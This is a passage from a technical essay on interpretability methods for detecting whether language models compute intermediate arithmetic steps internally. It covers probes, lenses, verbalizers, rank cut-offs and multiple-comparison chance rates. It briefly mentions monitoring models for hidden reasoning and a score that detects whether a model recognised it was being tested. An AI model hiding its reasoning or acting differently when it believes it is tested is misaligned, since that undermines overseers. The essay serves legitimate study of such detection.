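| Hidden states of an untrained model | The network's design alone passes on enough information | A trained model may copy 4 and 17 much more cleanly |
| The operands 4 and 17 only | The decoder can do the addition | It may still have read a stored 21 from the real state |
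| An unneeded result, such as 17 − 4 = 13 | The decoder can calculate from what the state holds | The model may have calculated 13 as well |

The first control needs the vectors of all the tokens, because the starting vector at "=" is practically the same in every prompt. A decoder given only that vector will fail, and almost any result from a later layer will look impressive by comparison.

The operands-only control is too strict for strong decoders. A decoder that can add will always recover 21 from 4 and 17, whether or not the model also stored 21, so using this control would mean rejecting steps that the model did compute. Comparing the sum with the difference, 13, is more informative. If the decoder recovers 13 as accurately as 21, its score is no reason to think that the model did the addition. If it recovers 21 far more accurately, then something in the state makes the sum easier to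 decode, most likely because the model did the addition.

### A trained readout for later steps

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used a readout that is part lens and part probe. Tele-Lens sends the hidden state h through a small trained network and then through the model's output matrix L:

softmax(GeLU((h + e_δ) A) B L)

The matrix A compresses the state to 256 numbers, GeLU is a nonlinear function, and B expands the result to the original size. The vector e_δ sets how many tokens ahead the readout predicts, and it is omitted when the target is the final answer. They trained a separate readout for each layer and each kind of target, on up to 4,000 problems from each of 12 tasks. The models were Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B they had trained on the tasks. Both models wrote out their reasoning, and the aim was to find out how early the targets could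 be predicted from the hidden states.

In the parity task, the model has to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In the task-trained model, the readout gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, about chance, after the model had counted the second-to-last digit, and 0.97 after it had counted the last. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.51 and 0.94. The prompt determines the answer, so an unlimited decoder could have computed it from the start. Tele-Lens evidently couldn't do the counting itself, so the late jump is good evidence that the information came from the model's written count. The readout may still have done the last small step, such as converting a count of seven to "odd".

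On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the readout found some signal of the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. Across nearly all the tasks, though, this early signal was less accurate than the answers the model gave without any written reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret it as a rough impression rather than the result of a plan. The readout also predicted the reasoning itself only a short way ahead. In the task-trained model, its top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens, but accuracy then fell, except on tasks with a very regular format.

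One of their results is probably not evidence of long-range planning, though it looks like it. At the start of the reasoning, the readout predicted the reasoning's total length well on parity and on a maximum-sum task. In both tasks, that length is roughly proportional to the length of the input, which the state also reflects. The prediction was poor on a third task, deciding whether two points lie on the same loop, where the length of the reasoning depends on the path between the points. Crediting the model with a plan in the first two tasks would be the same mistake as crediting it with computing 21 when the probe had done the addition.

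### Verbalizers on competition mathematics

A *verbalizer* is a language model that takes a hidden state as input and describes it in words. It is a far stronger decoder than any probe above, because it can do arithmetic and has often learned what a typical solution looks like. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, a forum post of June 2026, tests whether verbalizers can reveal how a model solves a problem when it has to answer immediately.

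Most of the test concerns natural language autoencoders, which consist of two networks, each starting as a copy of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, writes a text from a single hidden state and never receives the prompt or the answer. The second reconstructs the state from that text, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. The researchers used public autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

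The problems came from a set of about 900, of which roughly two thirds were from American middle-school competitions and the rest from Hungarian high-school ones. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and stated the problem five times. The verbalizer read the state at the last token before the answer, about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. Gemma solved only 15% of the full set and Llama 18%, so the researchers focused on the 123 easiest problems, of which each model solved 45.

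Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded every text, and the median counted. Absent meant that there was nothing relevant, and Spurious that anything relevant was clearly noise. The higher grades had a separate meaning for each measure:

| Grade | Values | Method | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Some possible intermediate values appear | A possible method appears | A reader could cherry-pick something that leads to the output |
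| Lax | These were probably the values | This was probably the method | The main line of thought is reasonably clear |
| Strict | The calculations are clear and complete | The method is there step by step | There is a full worked solution, right or wrong |

When Gemma answered correctly, 76% of the 45 texts at least hinted at reasoning that could have led to the answer, but only 16% resembled a chain of thought. For Llama the figures were 60% and 16%. When the models answered wrongly, hints appeared in 14% of Gemma's texts and 21% of Llama's, and only one text out of 156 resembled a chain of thought. The share of Gemma's correct-answer texts said to show reasoning could therefore be 76% or 16%, depending on how much interpretation the scorer allows. The verbalizer for Qwen2.5 was much worse than the other two.

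The best example is Gemma's text for a question about the slope of a line through two points, which contained the slope formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer 2. Other texts were less complete. For a question about how many bottles of water 12 boys and 3 leaders need at 3 bottles each, the text contained the useful value 15, but in the false equation "15 × 4 = 15". The graders gave it Lax for values. For a question about the diagonals of an octagon, the text contained the formula n(n−3)/2 and the answer 20, but neither of the intermediate values, 5 and 40, so it got Lax for method and Absent for values.

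The values grade is also one of the least reliable. Agreement between graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.985 for whether the text predicted the model's output, but 0.729 for method, 0.708 for coherence and 0.594 for values.

#### Is the text about the hidden state?

The researchers first checked whether the autoencoders were precise enough to capture details of a calculation. They compared each reconstruction with a trivial guess, the average state over all the problems:

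(mean error of the reconstruction) / (mean error of the average state)

A ratio above 1 means that the average does better. Across different problems, the average did better than Qwen2.5's autoencoder. It did better than all three autoencoders when only one number varied, the price of a soup can in a question about how many cans a dollar buys. The texts may still be useful, because a noisy reconstruction can contain a signal. Gemma's reconstructions were closer to the right variant than to the others, and Llama's were slightly closer, but Qwen2.5's were not. Still, a tool this noisy is a weak basis for claims about whether a state holds 15 or 16.

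The more serious worry is that the verbalizer makes up the steps. It could infer roughly what the problem is, guess the answer, and fill in plausible steps between them. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem statement alone. A single invented description usually gave a worse reconstruction than the verbalizer's text, but the best of ten gave one that was just as good. Low reconstruction error therefore can't show that the verbalizer's texts contain more than an informed guess.

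Their tests of an activation oracle for Qwen3 8B, a verbalizer that answers questions about hidden states, support the same conclusion. When the oracle had access to the states over the problem text, it reliably wrote good solutions that led to the right answer, about as often when Qwen3 had got the problem badly wrong. Without access to those states, it sometimes solved a different problem. Given a question about dividing 128 students into teams of eight, it wrote that 32 people make four groups, and the graders rated this explanation Strict for coherence.

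Earlier work makes this less surprising. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that verbalizers could pass some existing benchmarks from the input text alone and can reconstruct the prompt from hidden states. According to Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, such tools are trained partly to predict the text before or after the token whose state they receive. This teaches them to recover context, and a model that has recovered the problem can often solve it. The same question arises for Brauer and colleagues' study of filler tokens, which also used a language model as a judge.

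Some evidence suggests that the decoder is not working out the step itself. The autoencoders' texts rarely restated the problem accurately, which makes it less likely that they calculated the values from it, although a verbalizer may recover more than it writes down. The gap between right and wrong answers also persisted in the full set when the researchers looked only at Gemma texts that clearly predicted the output. Of these, 27% looked reasonably coherent before right answers, compared with 1 in 26 (about 4%) before wrong ones. This is consistent with the texts reflecting the model's real reasoning, but the autoencoders could also have invented the reasoning, because it is easier to make up a route to a right answer than to a wrong one.

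The paper on natural language autoencoders in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread suggests trusting claims more when they recur at several adjacent tokens. The slope formula and the 14/7 recurred at nearby layers. But neighbouring states contain information from the same prompt, so the decoder's guess based on that prompt could recur too.

The researchers also tried correcting Gemma's mistakes. They edited the apparent error out of a text and shifted the hidden state by the difference between the reconstructions of the edited and original texts. This fixed the answer in 11 of 65 promising cases, but a shift taken from another problem chosen at random fixed 10 of 65. So the corrections are almost no evidence that the texts had identified the real mistakes.

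The low scores don't show that the models lack intermediate values either. The autoencoders may be too noisy to pick them up, or models of this size may do little hidden reasoning on such problems.

### Weak or strong decoders

The argument for weak decoders is that they are less able to compute the value themselves. If a linear probe finds 42, the value is at least in a form that later layers could use without much computation. Restricting the decoder can also have little effect on accuracy. Hewitt and Liang cut their probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 and lost only 0.1 points of accuracy.

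The case for strong decoders is that a model may not store values in a form that is easy to read. Merin's standard probes, for example, mostly missed a digit that was present. Pimentel and colleagues argue that simple probes make such errors more likely. For someone who monitors a model for hidden reasoning, a miss may also be worse than a false positive.

Finding a value with a weak decoder is better evidence that it is present in usable form, while failing to find it with a strong decoder is better evidence that it is absent, provided that the strong decoder has enough training data and finds the value in cases where it must be there. A researcher who wants to make both claims can report how many steps decoders of several sizes find. If the count hardly changes between 10 hidden units and 1,000, it isn't a product of the larger decoder's extra capacity. If the steps appear only at 1,000,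 either the model stores them in a complicated form or the decoder is working them out, and the researcher needs the controls to tell which.

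## How high must a value rank before it counts as found?

A readout gives every candidate value a score, so the researcher has to decide what score is good enough. A *rank* cut-off (the top-k rule) accepts 21 if it is among the k highest-scoring candidates. A *probability* cut-off accepts it if its probability reaches a fixed level. A *margin* cut-off accepts it if its score exceeds another value's by a set amount. That other value can be the highest-scoring of the remaining candidates or a matched control, meaning a wrong number of similar size, such as 23.

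If s is the score, the three quantities are

rank(21) = 1 + (number of candidates that score higher than 21)

p(21) = exp(s_21) / Σ exp(s_u), summed over all candidates u

margin(21, 23) = s_21 − s_23 = ln p(21) − ln p(23)

The sum over candidates cancels in the margin, so the margin between 21 and 23 doesn't depend on any other token. The three measures can disagree badly. Here are some made-up readouts for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens:

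| Readout | Rank of 21 | Probability of 21 | Margin over the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: all other tokens have equal probability | 1 | 0.1% | +4.6 |
| Crowded: nine other numbers have 11% each | 10 | 1% | −2.4 |
| Close: 42 has 49% | 2 | 48% | −0.02 |

Under a first-place rule, 21 counts as found only in the flat readout, where its probability is 0.1%. Under a probability cut-off of 0.5%, it counts only in the crowded and close readouts. Under a top-10 rule, it counts in all three.

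Another problem with probability is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the scores keeps their order but changes the probabilities to 87%, 12% and 2%. The J-lens isn't fitted to predict the next token, so a J-lens probability of 10% doesn't mean the model has a 10% chance of writing any particular token.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the same top-10 rule for all four of their latent reasoning models, although the models differed in how widely they spread probability across tokens. In three of them, the top ten tokens held at least 90% of the probability for the median problem. In CODI built on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it took the top 5,000 tokens to reach 90%. A tenth-ranked token there outranks thousands of others that still carry some probability, so the top-10 rule was probably stricter for that model than for the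 other three.

A top-10 rule also counts values that rank second through tenth. When the four models answered wrongly, the correct answer was still among the top ten tokens at the answer position in 46.5% to 56.0% of cases. If a model always writes its top-ranked token, a first-place rule would have found the correct answer in none of these cases.

### The running sum at three cut-offs

The cut-off can also change the order in which steps seem to happen. For the running sum in Claude Opus 4.5, the J-lens ranks of 21, 42 and 49 rose together before the numbers reached first place one at a time, starting with 21 around layer 71 and 42 around layer 79. The ranks in this table are invented to fit that pattern:

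| Layer (0 to 100) | 40 | 50 | 60 | 71 | 79 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 900 | 70 | 14 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| 42 | 800 | 50 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 49 | 950 | 90 | 16 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

With a top-100 rule, all three numbers appear at layer 50, as if the model had computed them at the same time. With a top-10 rule, 42 appears at layer 60, before the 21 it depends on. The final answer appears at layer 71 under the same rule, which could suggest that the model had its answer before it had finished multiplying. Only a top-1 rule puts the steps in the order the calculation requires.

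Whether the cut-off changes the number of values found depends on which sites are read. At layer 96 alone, a first-place rule finds neither intermediate value, a top-10 rule finds only 42, and a top-100 rule finds both, so the score is 0%, 50% or 100%. If a hit at any layer is enough, all three rules score 100%, even though the cut-off completely changes when each value counts as found.

For this sum, independent evidence supports using first place as the cut-off for timing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's states over many prompts where the bracket had some other value, subtracted the average for prompts where it was 21, and added the difference to the state at a single layer. This changed the model's answer when applied around layer 71, but had no effect at earlier or later layers. The same edit for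 42 worked around layer 79, and for 49 only in the last few layers. These depths match the layers where each number reached first place, not the layers where all three were still rising together.

### How far down the list to look

Requiring a value to rank first may be too strict in general, because a hidden state can hold more than one thing. Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many by rebuilding hidden states from J-lens directions, adding directions until the next one helped less than a random direction would. The median was about 25 in the middle layers and near zero in the first third of the model. On this estimate, a value ranked hundredth is unlikely to be among the state's active contents. The estimate doesn't translate exactly into a top-25 rule, because near-duplicates, such as different spellings of one word, often take up several places in a ranked list.

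The low figure for early layers shows a weakness of all rank cut-offs. A top-10 rule accepts ten tokens at every site, even if the scores are little more than noise, so the number of chance hits grows with the number of sites searched.

The paper's experiments count a concept as present if it ranks first, or in the top 3, 5, 10 or 25, depending on the question. This doesn't harm comparisons within an experiment, but it means "present in the J-lens" has no single meaning across the paper.

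One of these experiments shows that a loose cut-off can count words the model hasn't read. The model read lists of 80 words, and at each comma the researchers counted the words that reached the top 25 at any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far reached it. When they all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 did within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet, evidently because the state represented the category. The same could happen with numbers. If the state at "=" represents only "a two-digit number comes next", 21 could reach the top 25 along with many wrong numbers.

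Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested for chance matches by searching for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even the best of five such solutions turned up 2% to 8% of the time, so a top-10 rule rarely found a whole solution by chance. Single steps could still match by chance much more often. For example, if each wrong number passes 30% of the time, independently of the others, a wrong three-number solution passes only 2.7% of the time (0.3 cubed).

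### Which candidates the value has to beat

A rank also depends on which tokens are candidates. Suppose the top six tokens at a site are "equals", "answer", "the", "42", "result" and "21". Then 21 ranks sixth among all tokens but second among numbers. Restricting the candidates to numbers can't worsen a number's rank, so at least as many values count as found for the same k.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe used both kinds of ranking. They searched the top ten of all tokens for a known solution. To reconstruct a solution without knowing it beforehand, they assumed that each step's result was the top-ranked integer.

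One of their problems shows how the top number can differ from the top token. Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, so the results of the steps are 30, 40 and 70. At one latent token of Coconut on GPT-2 Small, a formatting marker ranked first and 30 ranked second, so 30 was the top number but not the top token. At another, the marker ranked first again, followed by 5 and 8, so the top number was 5, which comes from the question and is not the result of any step.

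The same lists contain many wrong numbers. Where 30 ranked first, 20 was third and 300 tenth, and where 40 ranked first, 44 was third and 4 tenth. A top-10 rule would count any of these as found if a reference solution included it.

Small round numbers like 10, 20 and 100 are a particular risk because they are common in text, so they probably start with higher scores than 37 or 83 whatever the problem is. The Carmen lists are consistent with this but don't show that it's true, because the correct values there are also round. None of these studies measured the size of the difference. If it is large, a solution with round intermediate values will look better encoded than one without them.

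A researcher can correct for this by comparing each number's score with that number's average. Suppose 20 scores 9 at a site and 21 scores 8, but over many other problems 20 averages 8.5 and 21 averages 5. After subtracting the averages, 21 scores 3 and 20 scores only 0.5. Brauer and colleagues subtracted an average over examples in their filler-token search, which should remove much of this bias.

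Changing the problem is another way to catch numbers that rank high whatever the problem is. Dilgren and Wiegreffe verified a reconstructed step by changing one of its operands and checking whether the top-ranked integer became the new correct result. They made three such changes per step. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, they found a fully verified solution in 93% of correct answers if at least one of the three changes had to work, 84% if at least two did, and 67% if all three did. A number like 20 that ranks high in every problem would fail this test. But a number that fails isn't necessarily spurious, because the model may reorganise its working or miscalculate when the prompt changes.

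### Digits in a recurrent model

The choice of candidates also matters for baselines. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tracked ranks in Huginn-3.5B, which passes its hidden states through two blocks of layers, then repeatedly through the same four blocks, then through two final blocks. With 16 rounds of the repeated blocks, a state goes through 68 blocks in total. Huginn had to answer about 2,000 questions such as 2 × 3 + 1 without any written working, and it got only 19% right. The researchers kept 67 questions that it answered correctly and in which the intermediate value and the answer were different single digits.

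The researchers expected that if the model worked in steps, the 6 would rise in the ranking first and the 7 later. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few rounds. The final answer generally ranked higher than the intermediate value, although in most cases the order reversed around round six. They found little evidence of a hidden chain of thought, but allowed that one might exist in a subtler or more distributed form.

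The baseline was the word "the", which is too easy to beat. At the blocks used for the comparison, digits and minus signs made up much of the top five. One state's top five tokens were 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2, which is half of all the digits. If the top five were always five different digits chosen at random, a wrong digit would pass a top-5 rule half the time, and "the" would never pass. So an intermediate value that ranks far above "the" shows that the model is about to write a number, but not that it has computed that value. A wrong digit would have been a much better baseline.

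Two other choices make the order of the steps hard to judge. First, the curves show average ranks, which a few very poor ranks can dominate. For example, nine ranks of 1 and one rank of 1,000 average about 101. Second, Lu and colleagues based their main comparison on the blocks that agreed best with the model's final prediction. This may favour the final answer over the intermediate value, although they report that the other blocks showed no sign of step-by-step working either. Other evidence gives their conclusion some support. On school word problems without written working, increasing the number of rounds from 4 to 32 raised Huginn's accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.9%, whereas with written working it scored at least 24.9%.

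### Trying several cut-offs

Since no single k is clearly right, a researcher can try several. The forum post *Latent Reasoning Sprint #2* tried every k from 1 to 10 when searching for an answer in the six latent steps of CODI built on Llama 3.2 1B. Detection peaked at steps 2 and 4 every time. The author concludes that the peaks did not come from a particular choice of k.

That is fair about the location of the peaks, but it doesn't settle how often the model holds the value, because raising k can only add hits. The range of k is also narrow for this kind of model, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe's version spread its probability so thinly. And the post calls the detected value an intermediate answer in one place and the final answer in another, so it isn't clear which the peaks belong to.

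### Summaries without a cut-off

Some summaries avoid choosing k by using the whole ranking. The *reciprocal rank* is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/10 for tenth. Researchers usually average it over cases, though Gurnee and colleagues took the median over 100 concepts in an experiment where they planted a concept in the model's state. The measure gives most of its weight to the top of the list. Falling from first to second place lowers the score by 0.5, while falling from tenth to hundredth lowers it by only 0.09. The average also can't distinguish a value that always ranks second from one that ranks first in half of all cases and very low in the rest. Both score about 0.5, but if only first place counts as found, the first value is found in 0% of cases and the second in 50%.

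To compare lenses, Gurnee and colleagues instead used the area under the curve of detection against the logarithm of k. For a value with rank r, if k runs from 1 to K, the area works out as

1 − ln r / ln K

or zero if r is larger than K. With K = 1,000, first place scores 1, tenth place 0.67 and hundredth place 0.33. This treats each tenfold drop in rank as equally bad, so it takes more account of the middle of the list than the reciprocal rank does. It still depends on K: with K = 100, tenth place scores 0.5 instead of 0.67. And an average of 0.67 could mean that every value ranked tenth, or that two thirds of them ranked first and the rest were missing.

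Average probability has a similar problem. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, gave models a task that repeatedly applies a polynomial step. They measured the logit-lens probability of the correct intermediate value at each token position, averaged over examples and all layers. This is a reasonable way to find the position where a value becomes readable, but it hides which layers it is readable in. In a model with 16 layers, a probability of 80% in two layers and zero elsewhere averages 10%, the same as a steady 10% in every layer. A value like the 21 in the running sum, which leads the ranking only briefly, would score low on this measure.

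The remaining option is to average the margin between the value's log-probability and a control's, ln p(21) − ln p(23). A margin of 2.3 means that 21 is ten times as probable as the control. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar score to detect whether a model recognised that it was being tested. They subtracted the average log-probability of 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar", from the average for "fictional" and "simulation". The score agreed fairly well with a separate method based on verbalizers (an AUROC of 0.853, where 0.5 is chance).

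Unrelated words wouldn't work as controls for arithmetic, because any number will outrank "guitar" after "=". "The" didn't work for Huginn for the same reason. The controls have to be numbers, ideally equally common ones. Even then, a large gain over 23 doesn't mean 21 stands out, because 42 and a dozen other numbers could outrank both. A few extreme cases can also produce a good average when most steps show no gain.

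Plotting the detection rate against k for both the correct values and the controls is more informative than reporting it at a single k. Gurnee and colleagues did this for their word lists, using words that never appeared in the prompt as controls. Suppose the correct values pass 40% of the time at top-1, 75% at top-10 and 96% at top-100, while matched wrong numbers pass 1%, 30% and 90% of the time. The gap between them is 39 points at top-1, 45 at top-10 and only 6 at top-100, even though the detection rate for correct values is highest at top-100.

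## What happens when the best layer and position are picked for each step?

The cut-offs in the last section apply to a single site, but most searches cover hundreds. The running sum has 720 sites in a model with 60 layers, and 21 might pass the cut-off at only a few. Researchers often choose sites based on the results. With *best-site selection*, the researcher scores every site on the whole dataset and reports the highest score, such as the accuracy at the "=" in layer 43. With the *any-site rule*, each step gets its own site, so 21 could pass at layer 43 in one problem and at layer 12 in the next, and both would count.

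Best-site selection and the any-site rule both count some coincidences as encodings. Best-site selection often adds only a few percentage points, but the any-site rule can produce a count of 91% when the model has encoded nothing.

### One best site for the whole dataset

Imagine a probe that has to tell whether the bracket's result is odd or even, in a model whose states contain no information about this. Its true accuracy is 50% at each of 32 layers. On 200 test problems, the measured accuracy at a layer scatters around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 32 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer is expected to show

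50% + 2.07 × 3.5% ≈ 57%

A layer chosen beforehand would reach 56% about one time in twenty, but at least one of the 32 layers would do so about four times in five.

The error depends on how many test problems and sites there are. With 5,000 test problems, the best layer would be expected to score only 51.5%. With 200 problems and 720 independent sites, the best site would score about 61%. Real layers make similar mistakes because each one adds to the same running total, so the true error is smaller. If all 32 layers made identical predictions, choosing the best would make no difference.

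Brain-imaging researchers faced this problem earlier, because a scan measures activity in up to 100,000 small volumes called voxels. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, use the term "double dipping" for using the same data to select measurements and to analyse them. They found at least one such analysis in 57 (42%) of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They didn't conclude that all 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the affected result.

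Their demonstration used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to select voxels that responded differently between conditions. They then split the data, trained a simple decoder on one half and tested it on the other. The decoder identified both the type of object and the kind of judgement with over 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. When they replaced the scans with random numbers, the accuracy was just as high.

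After they selected the voxels on separate data, the accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the decoder could no longer identify the judgement at all, and its accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%. The distortion was much larger than in the layer example, probably because the decoder combined many voxels that each partly matched the correct labels by coincidence.

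This analysis had separate training and test data, but a split doesn't keep the result unbiased if the test problems are also used to choose the layer.

### A probe at every site

Picking the best layer and position for each step does little harm when the test set is large and the cut-off is high. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) studied models solving short chains of equations, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", in which every value is a single digit. The models solved them with written reasoning, and the study tested whether they had the values before they started writing.

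The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every combination of token position, layer and variable. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others, with no sum appearing in both sets. Problems of the same difficulty followed one template, so a given position played the same role in all of them. The researchers counted a value as decodable starting at the first token where the best layer's test accuracy exceeded 90%.

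The best combination of layer and position is picked using the test data, but noise can't explain the result. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two-equation problem has roughly 1,400 such combinations per variable. If every probe guessed independently among ten digits, the best would score about 12% on average. In all nine models, probe accuracy for B and for A passed 90% only in the equation of the written reasoning that states that variable's value. The same held for the three variables of a longer problem in Qwen2.5-7B, and the researchers report a similar pattern for other problems and other cut-offs.

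The lower accuracies are harder to interpret. Before the written reasoning began, the best site for A scored exactly 17.8% in five of the nine models. The identical figures suggest that the best probes were just giving the most common answer every time, so scoring above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits may not be evidence of even a weak signal.

B was more decodable at this stage, with the best site scoring between 29% and 67% depending on the model. One of the other templates includes a variable, C, that the solution doesn't need. Before the reasoning began, Qwen2.5-7B's best site scored 47.7% for B and 43.7% for C. The early signal for B is therefore weak evidence that the model had started on the solution, since an unneeded sum was almost as decodable. Kudo and colleagues also replaced the hidden states over B's equation in the prompt with states from another problem. This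 had almost no effect on the value of B that Qwen2.5-7B later wrote.

### A new site for every step

The any-site rule needs a different calculation. Let p be the probability that a wrong value passes the cut-off at one site. The value fails there with probability 1 − p, and it fails at all of m independent sites with probability (1 − p)^m. The probability that it passes somewhere is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^m

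For a top-10 rule over 100,000 equally likely tokens, p is 10/100,000, or 0.0001. If the readout ranks only the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and the value must rank first, p is 0.001. The table shows how the chance rate grows as the search covers more layers and positions.

| Search | Sites | Top 10 of 100,000 tokens | First of 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer at "=" | 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Ten layers at "=" | 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
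| All 60 layers at "=" | 60 | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 60 layers, 12 positions | 720 | 6.9% | 51% |
| 60 layers, 40 positions | 2,400 | 21% | 91% |

The first-place rule is much looser here than the top-10 rule, even though it sounds stricter, because the value is ranked against so few others. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017), a blog post on brain-image statistics, describes the same problem. One voxel above the cut-off is enough to claim a signal somewhere in the image, so false claims become more likely as the number of voxels grows.

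Picking the best site for each step makes longer prompts appear to contain more steps, because they offer more sites to pick from. On the grid of states that Brauer and colleagues saved in their filler-token study, an any-site top-10 rule would have a chance rate of about 5% with 10 positions and 38% with 100. More filler would seem to produce more hidden reasoning even if the model did nothing with it. Brauer and colleagues avoided this by pooling the sites into one ranking per problem.

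Picking the best site is most misleading when there are very few candidate values. A probe that must name a digit will guess the right one at about a tenth of all sites. With 22 independent sites, it will find any given digit at least once 90% of the time. This affects a side analysis in which Kudo and colleagues examined problems that Llama3.2-3B got wrong. They often found that the probe had predicted the correct value of B at an earlier token. The model may have had the value and lost it, but the finding is little evidence of that unless we know how often the probe also predicted a particular wrong digit at an earlier token.

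#### Correlated sites and common numbers

The sites in a prompt aren't independent, which lowers the chance rate. A wrong number that ranks high at layer 40 will usually rank high at layer 41 too, so the second site adds little chance of a new coincidence. If the 2,400 sites formed 240 groups of ten, with identical rankings within each group, the rates in the last row would fall from 21% to 2.4% and from 91% to 21%.

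Nichols and colleagues, who compared corrections for brain images, report limitations in estimating the number of groups and putting that into the formula. Even without this estimate, the chance rate can't exceed p × m, however the sites are correlated. For the top-10 rule with 2,400 sites, that bound is 24%.

Common numbers raise the rate because they make p larger. Assuming that a lens is equally likely to show any of 100,000 tokens is unrealistic at "=", where the model is about to write a number. Suppose that at one site in ten (240 sites), the top ten tokens include five numbers picked at random from 1 to 1,000. A wrong number then passes with probability 0.005 at each of these sites, so it passes at at least one of them 70% of the time. The rate is probably higher still for common numbers like 20.

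Position rules out some coincidences. In the running sum, the model can't compute 21 before it has processed "17", or 42 before it has processed the "2", which leaves 420 sites for 21 and 240 for 42. Searching only those sites cuts the chance rate for the first-of-1,000 rule from 51% to 34% for 21 and 21% for 42. A 21 that appears before "17" must be a coincidence, so the excluded positions also give an estimate of the chance rate, though a rough one, because a state at "calc" is less likely to rank numbers highly than a state at "=".

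### Two published any-site counts

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* applies the logit lens to LLaMA 3.2-3B on problems with three numbers from 1 to 9 and two operators. The search covered the top ten tokens in each layer, but the main figure counts only prompts where the intermediate result ranked first at some layer, which happened in 2,799 of 4,401 prompts (63.6%). The result appeared between layers 16 and 27.

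The paper's main text gives no chance rate for comparison, and the rate could be substantial because the numbers are so small. For illustration, if each of those 12 layers ranks one number first and 20 numbers are equally likely, a given wrong number would come first in at least one layer 46% of the time with independent layers, and 14% of the time if the 12 layers amounted to only three independent ones. These assumptions are made up, but they show how much the meaning of 63.6% depends on the unmeasured chance rate.

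The choice of problems may also have raised the count. The dataset as described allows problems such as (2 + 3) × 1, where the intermediate result and the answer are both 5. Because the model answered all 4,401 prompts correctly, a search that includes the last layer will always find the intermediate result ranked first in such problems.

One finding is evidence against coincidence. At the layer where the intermediate result first appeared, the researchers read the state after attention and again after the multilayer perceptron. In every case, the intermediate result ranked first only after the multilayer perceptron. Chance matches would probably have been spread over both components.

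The second count comes with a baseline. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude models to think about one thing while copying a sentence about another. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the "ook" of "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers, it showed the rest of the word.

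A trial counted as a success if the target ranked first in at least one combination of layer and position. When the model was told to think about the target, a substantial share of trials succeeded, and the share tended to be higher in larger models. Without that instruction, the rate was close to zero. When the model was told to ignore the target, the rate was lower than with the instruction to think about it, but still above zero.

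The near-zero baseline is about what the formula predicts. The paper reports 25 layers, so a ten-token sentence gives 250 sites. If 100,000 tokens were equally likely to rank first at each site, the value would rank first at one or more sites by chance 0.25% of the time. A large vocabulary therefore keeps chance hits fairly rare under the any-site rule when the value has to rank first.

However, the baseline prompt leaves out the instruction, so nothing in it brings up numbers. Adding the instruction may raise many numbers in the ranking, and some could reach first place without being the result of any calculation. To rule this out for "seven", we'd need to know how often "six" or "eight" came first under the same instruction.

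For a third task, in which the model silently counted the characters in a line, Gurnee and colleagues took every site where a number came first and calculated the share of those numbers that were right. Searching more sites doesn't automatically raise this share, because wrong numbers count against it. The safeguard was needed, since for a line of 40 characters the lens showed "forty" but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty".

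### Why researchers search every site

The alternative is a *fixed-site rule*, which reads every step at one site chosen in advance. This rule can miss steps because the right site varies. In the running sum, 21 and 42 reached first place at different layers, so a fixed-site rule with a first-place cut-off would have detected at most one of the two steps.

The site can also vary between problems of the same form, as the range from layer 16 to layer 27 in the operator-precedence study suggests. If each intermediate value ranked first in three consecutive layers, and the first of these was equally likely to be any layer from 16 to 25, an any-site search would find every value, while the best single layer would find 30% of them.

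Positions are an even bigger difficulty. Kudo and colleagues could compare positions across problems because all their problems followed a template. In ordinary word problems, the tenth token can play a different role in each problem, so the researcher has to define positions by role, such as "the last token of the question".

These are good reasons to search widely, but the researcher still needs a chance rate. A wide search is fair as long as the researcher knows how often it would appear to find an intermediate result that the model doesn't encode.

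### Choosing sites without the test results

One remedy is to choose the sites on separate data:

1. Divide the problems into a selection set and a test set, with no sum appearing in both.
2. Score every site on the selection set.
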